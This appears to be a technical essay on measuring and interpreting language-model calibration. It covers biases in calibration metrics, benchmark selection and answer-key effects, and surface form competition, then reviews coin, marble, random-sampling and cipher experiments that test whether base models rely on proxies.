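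Smoothing doesn't remove the upward bias in small samples, because the measure still takes absolute values. Błasiok and Nakkiran's software adds an interval by *bootstrapping*, or recalculating the result on many random resamples of the same questions. The interval shows how much the result varies, but it doesn't correct the bias, because chance deviations in the original sample carry over to the resamples. The measure also can't be negative, so its interval will nearly always lie above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. Comparing the result with simulated outcomes is therefore a better test for miscalibration.

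Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, point out that smoothing a curve requires choosing a width, just as binning does. They recommend plotting cumulative differences, which avoids that choice. With the questions sorted by confidence, the plot shows the running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the total number of questions. The line stays roughly flat where the model is calibrated and falls where it is overconfident. In a test of 1,000 questions, a group of 300 on which the model is overconfident by ten percentage points would lower the line by 0.03.

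None of these measures helps if overconfidence in one subject cancels underconfidence in another. A model whose 70% answers are right 60% of the time in chemistry and 80% of the time in history has no calibration error on an even mixture of the two. On a new test that is nine tenths chemistry, its accuracy is 62%, so the error is eight points. The model was just as overconfident about chemistry before, so this error shows that its probabilities were inexact, but not that they became less accurate on unfamiliar material.

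To find such cases, researchers can calculate the error separately for each subject in the familiar test, but the bins then get small again. If a test had 14,250 questions spread evenly over the 57 subjects of MMLU, each subject would have 250, and ten bins would leave an average of 25 in each. The *signed gap* for each subject, average confidence minus accuracy, is a better measure because it needs no bins and isn't biased upwards. With 250 questions and 70% accuracy, chance typically moves it by only about two points.

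### Hard questions allow larger errors

A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its error rate. It is off by 10 points on a test where it gets 90% right, and by 60 points on one where it gets 40% right. No overconfident model can do worse, because its average confidence can't exceed 100%:

$$\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues draw this limit in their plots of calibration error against accuracy. The limit on underconfidence instead rises with accuracy. With four options, a model's top answer gets a probability of at least 25%, so a model that gets 40% right can be underconfident by at most 15 points on average, and one that gets 90% right by at most 65.

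A harder test leaves more room for overconfidence and less for underconfidence, because accuracy is lower. For example, a model might have 94% confidence and 90% accuracy on a familiar test, and 64% confidence and 40% accuracy on an unfamiliar one. Its calibration error grows from 4 to 24 points, but in each case the error is 40% of the largest overconfidence possible at that accuracy. The larger error is real and matters to anyone who relies on the answers, but it doesn't by itself show that the model handles uncertainty differently on the new test. To test for that, a researcher can compare the model's confidence on the unfamiliar questions with its confidence on familiar questions that it answers about as accurately.

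### Questions that other models got wrong

Some tests are hard because their makers kept the questions that existing models failed. This can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. Consider 1,000 questions on which model A and model B are each 70% confident and 70% accurate. The two models learned from similar text, so they often make the same mistakes:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
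| A right | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If the test keeps only the 300 questions that B got wrong, A gets 100 of them right. Its accuracy is 33% but its confidence is still 70%, so it looks overconfident by 37 points. On the 700 discarded questions, its accuracy would have been 86% and it would have looked underconfident. If the two models' mistakes had been independent, A would have got 210 of the 300 right, and the selection would not have distorted its measured calibration.

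Unlike reweighting inputs, selecting questions partly by their answers can break the calibration of a model that gives the exact probability for every input. It changes how often a prediction comes true even among questions that look the same to the model.

SimpleQA is a test of this kind, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated on it. One possible reason is that selection can't cause much overconfidence when confidence is low. Answers given with 10% confidence can be overconfident by at most ten points, even if all of them are wrong. The base models may also have made different mistakes from the models used to select the questions. Testing the same models on the questions rejected from SimpleQA would make this encouraging result easier to interpret.

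*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) uses ARC, a set of school science questions in two parts. The "Easy" part contains questions that a retrieval system or a system based on word co-occurrence could answer, and the "Challenge" part contains the rest. A difference in calibration between the two parts can't show whether a model relies on a proxy such as word co-occurrence. A model that did should be overconfident on the Challenge questions. But a calibrated model whose mistakes overlap with those of the two simple systems should be overconfident there too, and underconfident on the Easy questions.

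Selection can also affect the answer options. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose how a text continues, and the test's makers generated endings with one language model and filtered them with another. Anyone using such a test should find out which models its makers used and whether the unfiltered questions are available for comparison.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, some of a calibrated model's correct answers will be marked wrong, and the model will look overconfident. On questions where its confidence is 99%, it agrees with the official answer about $0.99 \times 0.95 \approx 94\%$ of the time, so it looks overconfident by five percentage points. The effect is smaller at lower confidence. With four options and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, answers at 70% confidence are scored as 67% correct, and answers at 40% as 39% correct.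 The reliability diagram therefore bends away from the diagonal at the top, just as it does for a model that really is overconfident in its highest-confidence answers.

Wrong official answers can raise the ECE by no more than their share of the test, but selecting for difficulty makes that share much larger. Suppose 500 of 10,000 official answers are wrong, and a test maker keeps only the questions where a fairly good model disagrees with the official answer. The model gets 10% of the 9,500 questions with correct official answers wrong, which is 950, and it disagrees with nearly all of the 500 wrong official answers. Of the roughly 1,450 questions that remain, about 34% have a wrong official answer. On this test, a better model that always gave the true answer with 99% confidence would look about 65% accurate.

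An unfamiliar test may well have more of these mistakes than an old benchmark that many people have checked. To estimate how many there are, experts can check the official answers to a random sample of questions on which the model was confident, without seeing what it answered. The sample should include questions on which the model was marked correct, because checking only its apparent mistakes can never lower its score.

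When a second language model grades the answers, its mistakes have the same effect as mistakes in the answer key. The grader may also make more mistakes on unfamiliar subjects.

### Different words for the same answer

A model can also appear to break down because the researcher looked up the probability of the wrong string of words. Holtzman and colleagues call the cause *surface form competition*. In their example, a question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model spreads its probability over every possible wording, including the much more common "bathtub".

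The model might give "bathtub" 60%, "whirlpool bath" 1% and the wrong option "puddle" 3% (these numbers are invented). A common procedure takes only the probabilities of the listed options and rescales them to add up to 100%. If the only listed options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", then "puddle" gets 75%. The model now seems confidently wrong, even though it gave 61% to some kind of bath. Counting both wordings before rescaling would give the bath 95%. Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.", but it chooses correctly when that option reads "USA".

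Holtzman and colleagues suggest dividing each option's probability by the probability it has after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". This keeps an option from scoring low just because its wording is rare. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58%. However, the resulting scores aren't probabilities and can be greater than 1, so they must be converted into probabilities before one can check their calibration.

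Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) note in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that an improvement in accuracy may have other causes, and they offer a more direct check. They add up the probabilities of the listed options exactly as written. The remainder is the most that other wordings could have taken. If "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, the remainder is 10%. Even if all of it belonged to other words for a puddle, "whirlpool bath" would still lead, 55% to 45%, so competition can't have changed the model's choice.

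The same bound is useful for calibration, although Wiegreffe and colleagues apply it only to accuracy. In this example, the model's confidence in the bath, counting all wordings, must be between 55% and 65%. In the example with "bathtub", the probabilities of the listed options add up to only 4%, so the bound allows almost any confidence and a reported probability means little.

Listing the options in the prompt largely solves this problem. When the prompt also included two solved examples, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that competition could have changed an instruction-tuned model's answer in at most 5% of cases on each of three datasets. But for some base models, including OPT 30B and a smaller version of GPT-3, listing the options substantially lowered accuracy, even though the models put their probability on those options. A researcher should therefore check both accuracy and the total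 probability on the options before using this format to measure calibration.

Sampling many replies and grouping them by meaning avoids competition between different wordings of the same answer only if the grouping works. Suppose 25 of 50 replies are "Seattle", 15 are "Seattle, WA" and 10 are "Portland". The model's confidence in Seattle is 80%, but it appears to be 50% if the grouping program treats the first two as different answers. If Seattle is correct, this error makes the model look 30 percentage points more underconfident than it is.

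Sampling too few replies can also make a model look overconfident. If a model gives each of 50 answers a probability of 2%, the most common answer among 50 replies will usually appear three or four times, for a measured confidence of 6% or 8%. The model then looks overconfident by about five points. This error is largest when answers scatter widely, as they should on unfamiliar questions. Researchers can avoid it by using half of the replies to find the most common answer and the other half to measure how often it occurs.

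### Prompts and sampling settings

A change in the prompt can worsen calibration even when the subject stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that lettered options and solved examples both improved calibration. If a familiar benchmark comes with five solved examples and a new test has none, the missing examples may explain some of the difference in calibration. Kadavath and colleagues also drew their examples at random from the test itself. This makes an unfamiliar test more familiar, so a good result shows how the model performs after it has seen a few examples of the material.

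The wording of a question can also affect a model's measured confidence. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this with paraphrases such as "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They split the variation in a model's answers into the part that occurs when the same wording is repeated and the part that comes from changing the wording. If changing the wording causes a lot of variation, confidence measured with one wording isn't a good guide to the model's confidence in general.

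Their remedy is to combine replies to several paraphrases. They report that this improves calibration, but their metric is AUROC, which measures only how well uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Combining paraphrases also tends to lower confidence. If a model gives an answer 90% confidence under three wordings and 30% under two others, the combined confidence is 66%. Lowering confidence helps calibration if the model was overconfident, but can worsen it if the model was underconfident.

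The wording of a question can be evidence about the text it comes from. If questions without capital letters appear mostly on forums where people often answer wrongly, a model that predicts text well should change its probabilities when the capitals disappear. Cox and colleagues regard sensitivity to wording as a sign that a model has learned particular strings of words instead of their meaning, which would be a kind of proxy. To support this explanation, the paraphrases would have to be equally likely to occur in the same kind of text.

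Sampling settings can also make a calibrated model look overconfident. Programs that generate text often use a temperature below 1, which makes likely answers even more likely. If a model assigns 70% to one of two possible one-word answers, a temperature of 0.5 raises that to 84%, so the model looks overconfident by 14 points. At a temperature of zero, it gives the same answer every time and looks overconfident by 30 points. Some programs also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which has a similar effect. Calibration should be measured at a temperature of 1, without discarding any tokens.

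The largest differences in measured calibration come from using different kinds of confidence, since base models whose probabilities for answer letters are close to calibrated can be badly calibrated in the percentages they write. A comparison that used letter probabilities for the familiar test and written percentages for the unfamiliar one would be almost useless for measuring the effect of familiarity.

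### Models and questions with the wrong label

Researchers might measure everything correctly but misjudge which questions are unfamiliar to a model, because developers rarely publish their training data, which may include public tests. One of the four sets that Nakkiran and colleagues used, OpenMathInstruct-2, is a published collection of training data for mathematics. About 16% of its problems come from GSM8K, another of the four sets. A model whose pretraining data included the collection may have been trained on these problems together with their solutions.

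If a familiar test has leaked into the training data, a model's calibration can appear to break down on a new test when it hasn't. Suppose a model has memorised 60% of an old benchmark and is 99% confident and 99% accurate on that part. On the rest, it is 70% confident and 55% accurate, so its average confidence on the whole benchmark is six points higher than its accuracy. On a new test of similar difficulty that it hasn't seen, the gap is 15 points. The model is exactly as overconfident on the new questions as on the old ones it hadn't memorised, but its calibration seems to have got much worse. If the "unfamiliar" test is also in the training data, it can hide a real breakdown, because the model may remember the answers and be rightly confident in them.

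When the training corpus is public, as it is for the Pythia models, researchers can search it for the test questions. Otherwise, they can write new questions that closely match the old ones in subject and difficulty. Lower accuracy on the new questions would suggest that the model had memorised the old ones. Researchers can also ask about events that happened after the training data ends, though these questions may be harder for other reasons.

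The label "base model" is uncertain too. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe three of their models as trained only to predict the next token "to the best of publicly-available knowledge". Developers can say more about their own models. Kadavath and colleagues, for example, state that about 10% of their pretraining data was code, and they left out versions fine-tuned on Python. But readers still can't tell from this how much of the corpus consisted of questions with answers.

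Adding instructions and responses to the pretraining corpus doesn't necessarily harm calibration, because the model still minimises log loss on them. Text written by other language models is a more serious problem. In an earlier example, reinforcement learning raised a model's confidence from 70% to 94.5%, although its answer was still right only 70% of the time. If a new base model learned about such questions entirely from that model's writing, it would give the same answer 94.5% of the time. If half of the relevant text came from people who were right 70% of the time, as the original base model's probabilities implied, it would do so about 82% of the time. Either way, the new model would be calibrated to its corpus but overconfident about the world, even though it used no proxy. Developers often filter such text for correct answers, which would change these numbers, so a reader needs to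 know whether they did.

### What a report of a breakdown should state

- The exact model, every known stage of its training, and whether its corpus included instructions or text written by other models.
- Why the researchers consider the questions unfamiliar, and how they checked whether the model had seen them.
- How they chose the questions, and whether any model's failures influenced the choice.
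- Who decided which answers were correct, and an estimate of how often the official answers and the grading are wrong.
- The full prompt, including the number and source of solved examples.
- How they obtained the confidence, with the temperature, the number of replies and the method of grouping them, or the total probability of the listed options.
- The number of questions, the accuracy and the signed gap for each test, and for each large subject within it.
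- The calibration measure with its bins or smoothing width, an interval, and the score that a perfectly calibrated model would get on a test of the same size.

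## Tests in which the right probability is known

An ordinary calibration test has to average over many answers, so noise and grading mistakes can distort it. If a prompt instead describes a random draw from a bag of 30 red and 70 blue marbles, the probability of blue is known to be 70%, so that single prompt shows how far off the model's probability is. A researcher can also change the numbers, the colours and their order to build prompts on which a suspected proxy would fail.

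Experiments with coins, dice, urns and artificial sequences set models three different tasks, and a model that predicts text perfectly would not necessarily give the computed probability in all of them:

| Task | Example | What a perfect predictor of text would do |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from data | The prompt lists 50 coin flips and the model predicts the next | Estimate the coin's bias from the flips |
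| Choosing by stated chances | The prompt describes a bag and the model completes a sentence about the marble someone drew | Follow what writers do in such sentences |
| Sampling on request | The prompt asks for a random number, many times over | Answer as people in the corpus answer such requests |

### Coins in texts

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 versions of a prompt such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads, some strongly.

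A faithful predictor of text need not assign "heads" a probability of 50% here, because its target is how often writers continue with "heads", even if their coins were fair. Some models have no single token for "tails" and build it from two pieces, which suggests that it is the rarer word. A higher probability for "heads" is therefore not evidence that a model is using a proxy.

In the next experiment, the researchers began the prompt with a statement that the writer's coins land on heads a certain percentage of the time. The statement had little effect on base models, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. A model that always gives 70% is off by 30 points when the stated figure is 100%, and by 70 points when it is zero. This result is harder to explain away than the previous one, because few writers would say that their coins never land on heads and then report heads.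 Post-trained models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was zero or 100%. Among the Pythia base models, going from 70 million to 12 billion parameters made no substantial difference.

These base models may have relied on how often "heads" follows such phrases, or they may have been unable to connect a percentage with the word it describes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

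### Marbles, order and names

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, tested on a larger scale whether models' probabilities match the chances stated in a prompt. They built 165,000 prompts from five templates, 300 pairs of numbers and every ordered pair of eleven colours. In one example, a bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, although the correct probability is 50.3%.

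The error measure they report is a distance between two sets of probabilities. When two options share all the probability, this distance is $\sqrt{2}$ times the error in either one, so one can convert the published averages into percentage points:

| Source of the probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| A fixed 70% for the more numerous colour | 11 points |
| A random split, at most 73 to 27 | 19 points |
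| GPT-3.5 | 21 points |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 28 points |
| A fixed 100% for the more numerous colour | 33 points |

No model did better than the random split.

Part of the error came from features that don't affect the chances, such as the order and names of the colours. GPT-4o mini often chose the colour that the prompt mentioned first, while the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B often chose the second. For a bag with 51 purple and 98 white marbles, GPT-4o mini assigned purple a probability of 99.8%, when the correct value was 34%. GPT-4o mini tended to choose the first colour when white came second, but the more numerous colour when white came first.

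These results describe post-trained models. Lovering and colleagues left the base models' calibration out of the main results because these models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, as a sentence can continue in many other ways. A second test, in which the model picks a whole number from a short interval, suits base models better because they put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. If the models had treated all valid numbers as equally likely, as they should have, the most probable number would have received 23% on average. Base models gave it 28%, and post-trained models gave it 66%. This agrees with other evidence that post-training sharpens probabilities.

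The computed chance may also not be the right target. The researchers told the post-trained models to produce words with probabilities that match the numbers, but a model has to learn what such an instruction means, and training on rewards mostly teaches it to give the best single answer. A base model predicts text, and an author who mentions a bag with one red marble and 99 blue ones may well do so because somebody is about to draw the red one.

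Lovering and colleagues also suspected that the frequency of the numbers themselves affects the error. They estimated this frequency from Dolma, a public corpus of three trillion tokens. The error on coloured objects increased with the difference in frequency between the two numbers for base models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.71, but decreased for the OpenAI models.

Number frequency could be acting as a proxy, but the imbalance between the colours is a simpler explanation. Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, so two numbers that differ greatly in frequency often make a lopsided bag. Suppose a hedging model always splits its probability evenly between the colours, and a sharpened model always puts all of it on the more numerous colour. With 8 red and 9 blue marbles, the hedging model is off by 3 percentage points and the sharpened model by 47. With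 2 red and 9 blue, they are off by 32 and 18. The hedging model gets worse and the sharpened model gets better, as in the data, although neither uses frequency. A better test would keep the ratio fixed and compare common numbers with rare ones, such as 20 and 40 with 23 and 46.

### Random numbers on request

People are bad at producing randomness, so a model that imitates them should be too. Lovering and colleagues asked ten volunteers to write unpredictable sequences of 100 heads and tails. Only 7% of these sequences passed a statistical test for independence, compared with 98% from a random number generator. Sequences from three GPT models, also told to be random, passed between 19% and 43% of the time.

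Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, asked whether a little training could repair this. They trained small adapters for twelve models with 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, most of them already post-trained. The training examples were requests for one random number from a named distribution with given parameters.

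They tried two kinds of training. One teaches the model the right probability of every possible next token. Suppose each digit is a token, and the requested distribution gives the number 1 a probability of 20%, 10 a probability of 30% and 2 a probability of 50%. The first digit should then be "1" half the time, and after "1" the model should stop with a probability of 40% and write "0" with a probability of 60%. The other kind trains the model with ordinary log loss on numbers drawn from the distribution. After the same number of training steps, the two did about equally well.

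The researchers trained the models on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. For each request, they sorted 1,000 sampled numbers and measured how far each was from where it should have been. This error fell by a median factor of two to four. One of the test families had four peaks at positions given in the prompt, while no distribution in training had more than one peak inside its range.

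Changing the temperature could not achieve the same result. Even when the researchers chose the best temperature for each request after seeing the results, the smallest Qwen model was the only one whose original version beat both trained versions. Uniform sharpening therefore does not fully explain the poor sampling.

The repair was easy, perhaps because the models already encoded the distributions and only had to learn to use them. The shorter training took just 189 steps and also changed the answers to requests that mention no distribution. When asked for things such as a random city or food, the largest Gemma model gave distinct answers in 6% of samples before training and 40% after. Baldelli and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gu and colleagues, in which frontier models could convert a random seed from the prompt into a draw from the requested distribution but failed when they had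 to generate the randomness themselves.

But 189 steps amount to about 6,000 examples, each with a complete set of target probabilities, which may be enough to teach a general rule for turning parameters into digits. Some of the new families, such as a bell curve with its ends cut off, are also close variants of old ones. The transfer was also uneven. Both Llama models gave less varied answers after training, and many models got worse at arithmetic.

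To help decide this, researchers could train the same models on scrambled definitions as a control, so that "Poisson", for example, always means a uniform distribution. If the models learned the true definitions much faster than the scrambled ones, they must have contained some information about the true ones before this training.

Even a latent ability wouldn't by itself show that the models had used a proxy, since their original training never rewarded them for drawing from a named distribution. The experiment does fit the theory of local loss optimality, because minimising log loss made the models much better calibrated on requests for such draws once those requests made up all of the training data.

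### Learning from a run of flips

Predicting from data is the task closest to what a base model learns in training. Suppose someone's initial beliefs about a coin are worth $\alpha$ imaginary heads and $\beta$ imaginary tails. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, Bayes' rule gives the next flip a chance of heads of

$$\frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}.$$

With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, which treats every bias as equally likely beforehand, the probability of heads on the next flip after seven heads in ten flips is 8/12, or 67%. An initial preference for heads matters less as flips accumulate.

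Gupta and colleagues found that the models' predictions improved in this way. Three flips in the prompt helped considerably, but even 100 didn't remove the error. To study how the models update, they used sequences of 100 flips in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first half and 25% for the second. The formula fitted the models' predictions much better with a discount $\gamma$, which multiplies the weight of everything seen so far by $\gamma$ before each new flip is added with a weight of 1.

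The researchers describe the discount as slight, but for some models it is severe. In a long sequence, the latest flip has a share of $1-\gamma$ in the estimate, and the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ flips:

| Base model | Best-fitting $\gamma$ | Share of the latest flip | Equivalent number of flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 5 |
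| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 3 |
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 67% | 2 |

A model with a $\gamma$ of 0.33 does little more than repeat the last result. It may be using that result as a proxy for the coin's bias, or it may be discounting old flips as a Bayesian would if she thought the coin might change, and in these sequences the coin did change. One could separate these explanations by writing several hundred flips of a coin that never changes into the prompt. A Bayesian would gradually conclude that the coin is stable and discount old flips less, whereas a model that copies recent results would not.

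Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that works for any prior. If the order of the flips doesn't matter, the next flip and the tenth from now must have the same chance of heads, given what the model has seen so far:

$$P(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1 \dots Z_n) = P(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1 \dots Z_n)$$

Under the *martingale property*, a forecaster doesn't expect her own forecast to move in either direction. In the example with seven heads in ten flips, the chance of heads is 2/3. It rises to 9/13 after another head and falls to 8/13 after a tail. Weighted by the chances of a head and a tail, these average 2/3. If a model started at 2/3 but moved to 75% after a head and 60% after a tail, the average would be 70%, so imagining one more flip would raise its estimate without new evidence.

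To check this, Falck and colleagues had models continue a sequence of 50 flips many times and compared the results with a Bayesian reference model. Most models passed when the continuations had 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but failures were more common with 100 flips. Small mistakes accumulate in longer continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each flip, about 22% of 25-flip continuations will contain at least one, compared with 63% of 100-flip continuations. In a test with numbers from a bell curve, all models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

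Passing shows less than it may seem to. A model that always says 70% passes, and so does one that discounts old flips. If its estimate is $p$ and its evidence so far has a total weight of $S$, its expected estimate after the next flip is

$$\frac{\gamma p S + p}{\gamma S + 1} = p.$$

The model that nearly repeats the last flip would therefore pass too, although its predictions depend heavily on the order of the flips. Another check by Falck and colleagues can detect this dependence. As the prompt grows, a Bayesian becomes more certain of the coin's bias, so her continuations should resemble each other more. For Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, the spread of the continuations shrank too slowly, as one would expect if old flips stopped influencing their predictions.

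Failing such a test is also limited evidence that a model estimates probabilities unfaithfully. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt isn't Bayesian, but their test assumes that the order of the examples doesn't matter. Lists of numbers in real texts often rise, fall or repeat, so a faithful predictor of text might reasonably give more probability to numbers that continue a pattern.

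All of these studies look only at a model's output, but *belief states* offer a way to look inside the model. Suppose a dealer secretly uses one of two coins, one with a 75% chance of heads and the other with a 25% chance, and swaps them before 2% of flips. An observer who begins with no idea which coin is in use will be 75% sure of the first one after seeing a head. Allowing for a swap, she is 74% sure that the next flip will use that coin, which gives heads a 62% chance. After a second head, she is 88% sure for the next flip, and the chance of heads is 69%. Her belief state is the set of probabilities she gives to the hidden possibilities, here the two coins, and it determines the best prediction.

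*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) looks for such states in networks trained on artificial sequences from a hidden process. For one of these processes, the possible belief states form a fractal in two dimensions. A linear projection of the network's final activations closely resembled this fractal, and the resemblance was closer when log loss was lower. This is more direct evidence of estimation than a good calibration score, because a network that had learned only a convenient correlate of the probabilities would be unlikely to contain the whole pattern. However, the networks were trained only on the process in question, so the result shows what training on log loss can produce, not what a large model does with unfamiliar text.

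### How common an answer is

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, studied one possible proxy in detail: how common an answer is as text. They used tasks with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a message in which every letter has moved 13 places along the alphabet. Someone who can do this reliably should do it equally well for any message.

The easiest messages were sentences from a news site. For others, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and for the hardest they also shuffled the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The researchers had checked that the encoded messages were about equally improbable in all conditions, so the difference must come from how probable the answers were. When GPT-4 had to put a reversed list of words back in order, its accuracy was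 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was an unlikely one.

Its mistakes fit the same explanation. The researchers had changed a single word in some sentences. In one, people were building a bridge "of their owl", which GPT-4 decoded as "of their own". Across such sentences, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the expected word more often than the correct one. With a less familiar cipher, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the message.

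The models were also better at common tasks than at rare ones. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. It sorted 82% of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80% in descending order, which texts mention about equally often. But the gap on word lists may only show that practice helps, whereas the preference for common answers looks more like a proxy.

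McCoy and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule predicts this preference. The probability of an answer given an encoded message is proportional to

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

For someone who decodes perfectly, the first factor is zero for every answer but one, so it makes no difference how common the answer is. Someone who might make mistakes must take this into account. Suppose she decodes the last word as "owl", a result she gets 90% of the time when the word is "owl" and 2% of the time when it is "own". The result is therefore 45 times as likely if the word is "owl" as if it is "own". But if "own" is 1,000 times as common in this position, the odds are still 22 to 1 in favour of "own". Across ordinary messages in which she reads "owl", she is right to be 96% confident that the word is "own". On the altered sentences she is wrong every time, because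 the researchers chose them for their unlikely answers.

A model that decodes badly could therefore prefer common answers and still estimate probabilities faithfully. In such a model, more accurate decoding should make the preference go away. If our decoder misread "own" as "owl" only once in 100,000 cases, she would be 99% confident in "owl". She should also trust her working more after seeing solved examples in which the messages contain odd words. A model that simply scores answers by how familiar they look would respond much less to either change.

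McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. o1 was a better decoder, but it still decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and only 47% of those with the least probable. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. The advantage of common tasks largely disappeared. For example, GPT-4 had an accuracy of 3% at forming words from the second letters of other words, while o1 had 99.9%. Some of that advantage returned on harder versions of the tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter.

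o1 decoded better and still favoured common answers, which counts somewhat against the idea that the preference comes only from bad decoding. But its working was far from perfect, and nobody measured how reliable it was on answers that are equally common. All of these tests also recorded whether the answer was right, not how probable the model considered it, so the models could have been well calibrated about their own mistakes. And o1 is two years old, so its results don't show how strong the effect is in current models.

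### A procedure for testing a proxy

These experiments suggest how one could test a base model for a proxy more conclusively.

The first step is to define the proxy precisely enough to compute it without the model. One such proxy is the number of times the colour's name occurs in the training corpus, which one can count for models with a public corpus. "Surface patterns" is too vague.

The prompt should then make the computed chance the right prediction of the text that follows as well. It could contain a log of earlier draws from many different bags, with each line giving a bag's contents and the result, instead of a story about a bag. If the logged results came from random draws, the best prediction for the next result gives each colour a probability equal to its share of the bag.

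Next come inputs on which the proxy and the right probability disagree. Suppose that "red" is 1,000 times as common as "mauve". One bag holds 70 red and 30 mauve marbles, another 30 red and 70 mauve. The order of the colours should vary, so that a preference for the first or second one averages out. Let $q$ be the right probability of red, $m$ the model's probability, and $F$ the ratio of the two words' frequencies. A simple way to describe the model's behaviour is

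$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = a \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + b \ln F.$$

A faithful predictor has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Uniform sharpening raises $a$ and leaves $b$ at zero. A model that relies partly on word frequency has a positive $b$:

| Model | Probability of red with 70 red marbles | Probability of red with 30 red marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) | 70% | 30% |
| Sharpened ($a = 2$, $b = 0$) | 84% | 16% |
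| Partly relies on frequency ($a = 1$, $b = 0.3$) | 95% | 77% |

The last two models both look overconfident when tested with only the first bag, but they can be told apart by adding the second. Changing the temperature multiplies $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so the test also works on a post-trained model if post-training only sharpened its probabilities.

A positive $b$ could still mean that the model can't compute the right probability. To check this, researchers should ask it separately, in a lettered format, which colour has more marbles and what share of the marbles is red. If it answers these questions well for both colours but still assigns red a probability of 77% in the second bag, its prediction doesn't reflect information it can report when asked.

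Finally, the test needs more than one kind of prompt, because a quirk of wording can affect every result. The 165,000 problems about coloured objects came from only five templates. When Lovering and colleagues tried 500 new templates on three models, the average error hardly changed for two of them but rose by about eight points for the third. A better test would use several settings, such as marbles, cards, surnames, cities and other languages, and treat each setting as one observation. If word frequency had no effect and the estimates of $b$ varied only by chance, the estimates from ten independent settings would all be positive about once in a thousand attempts.
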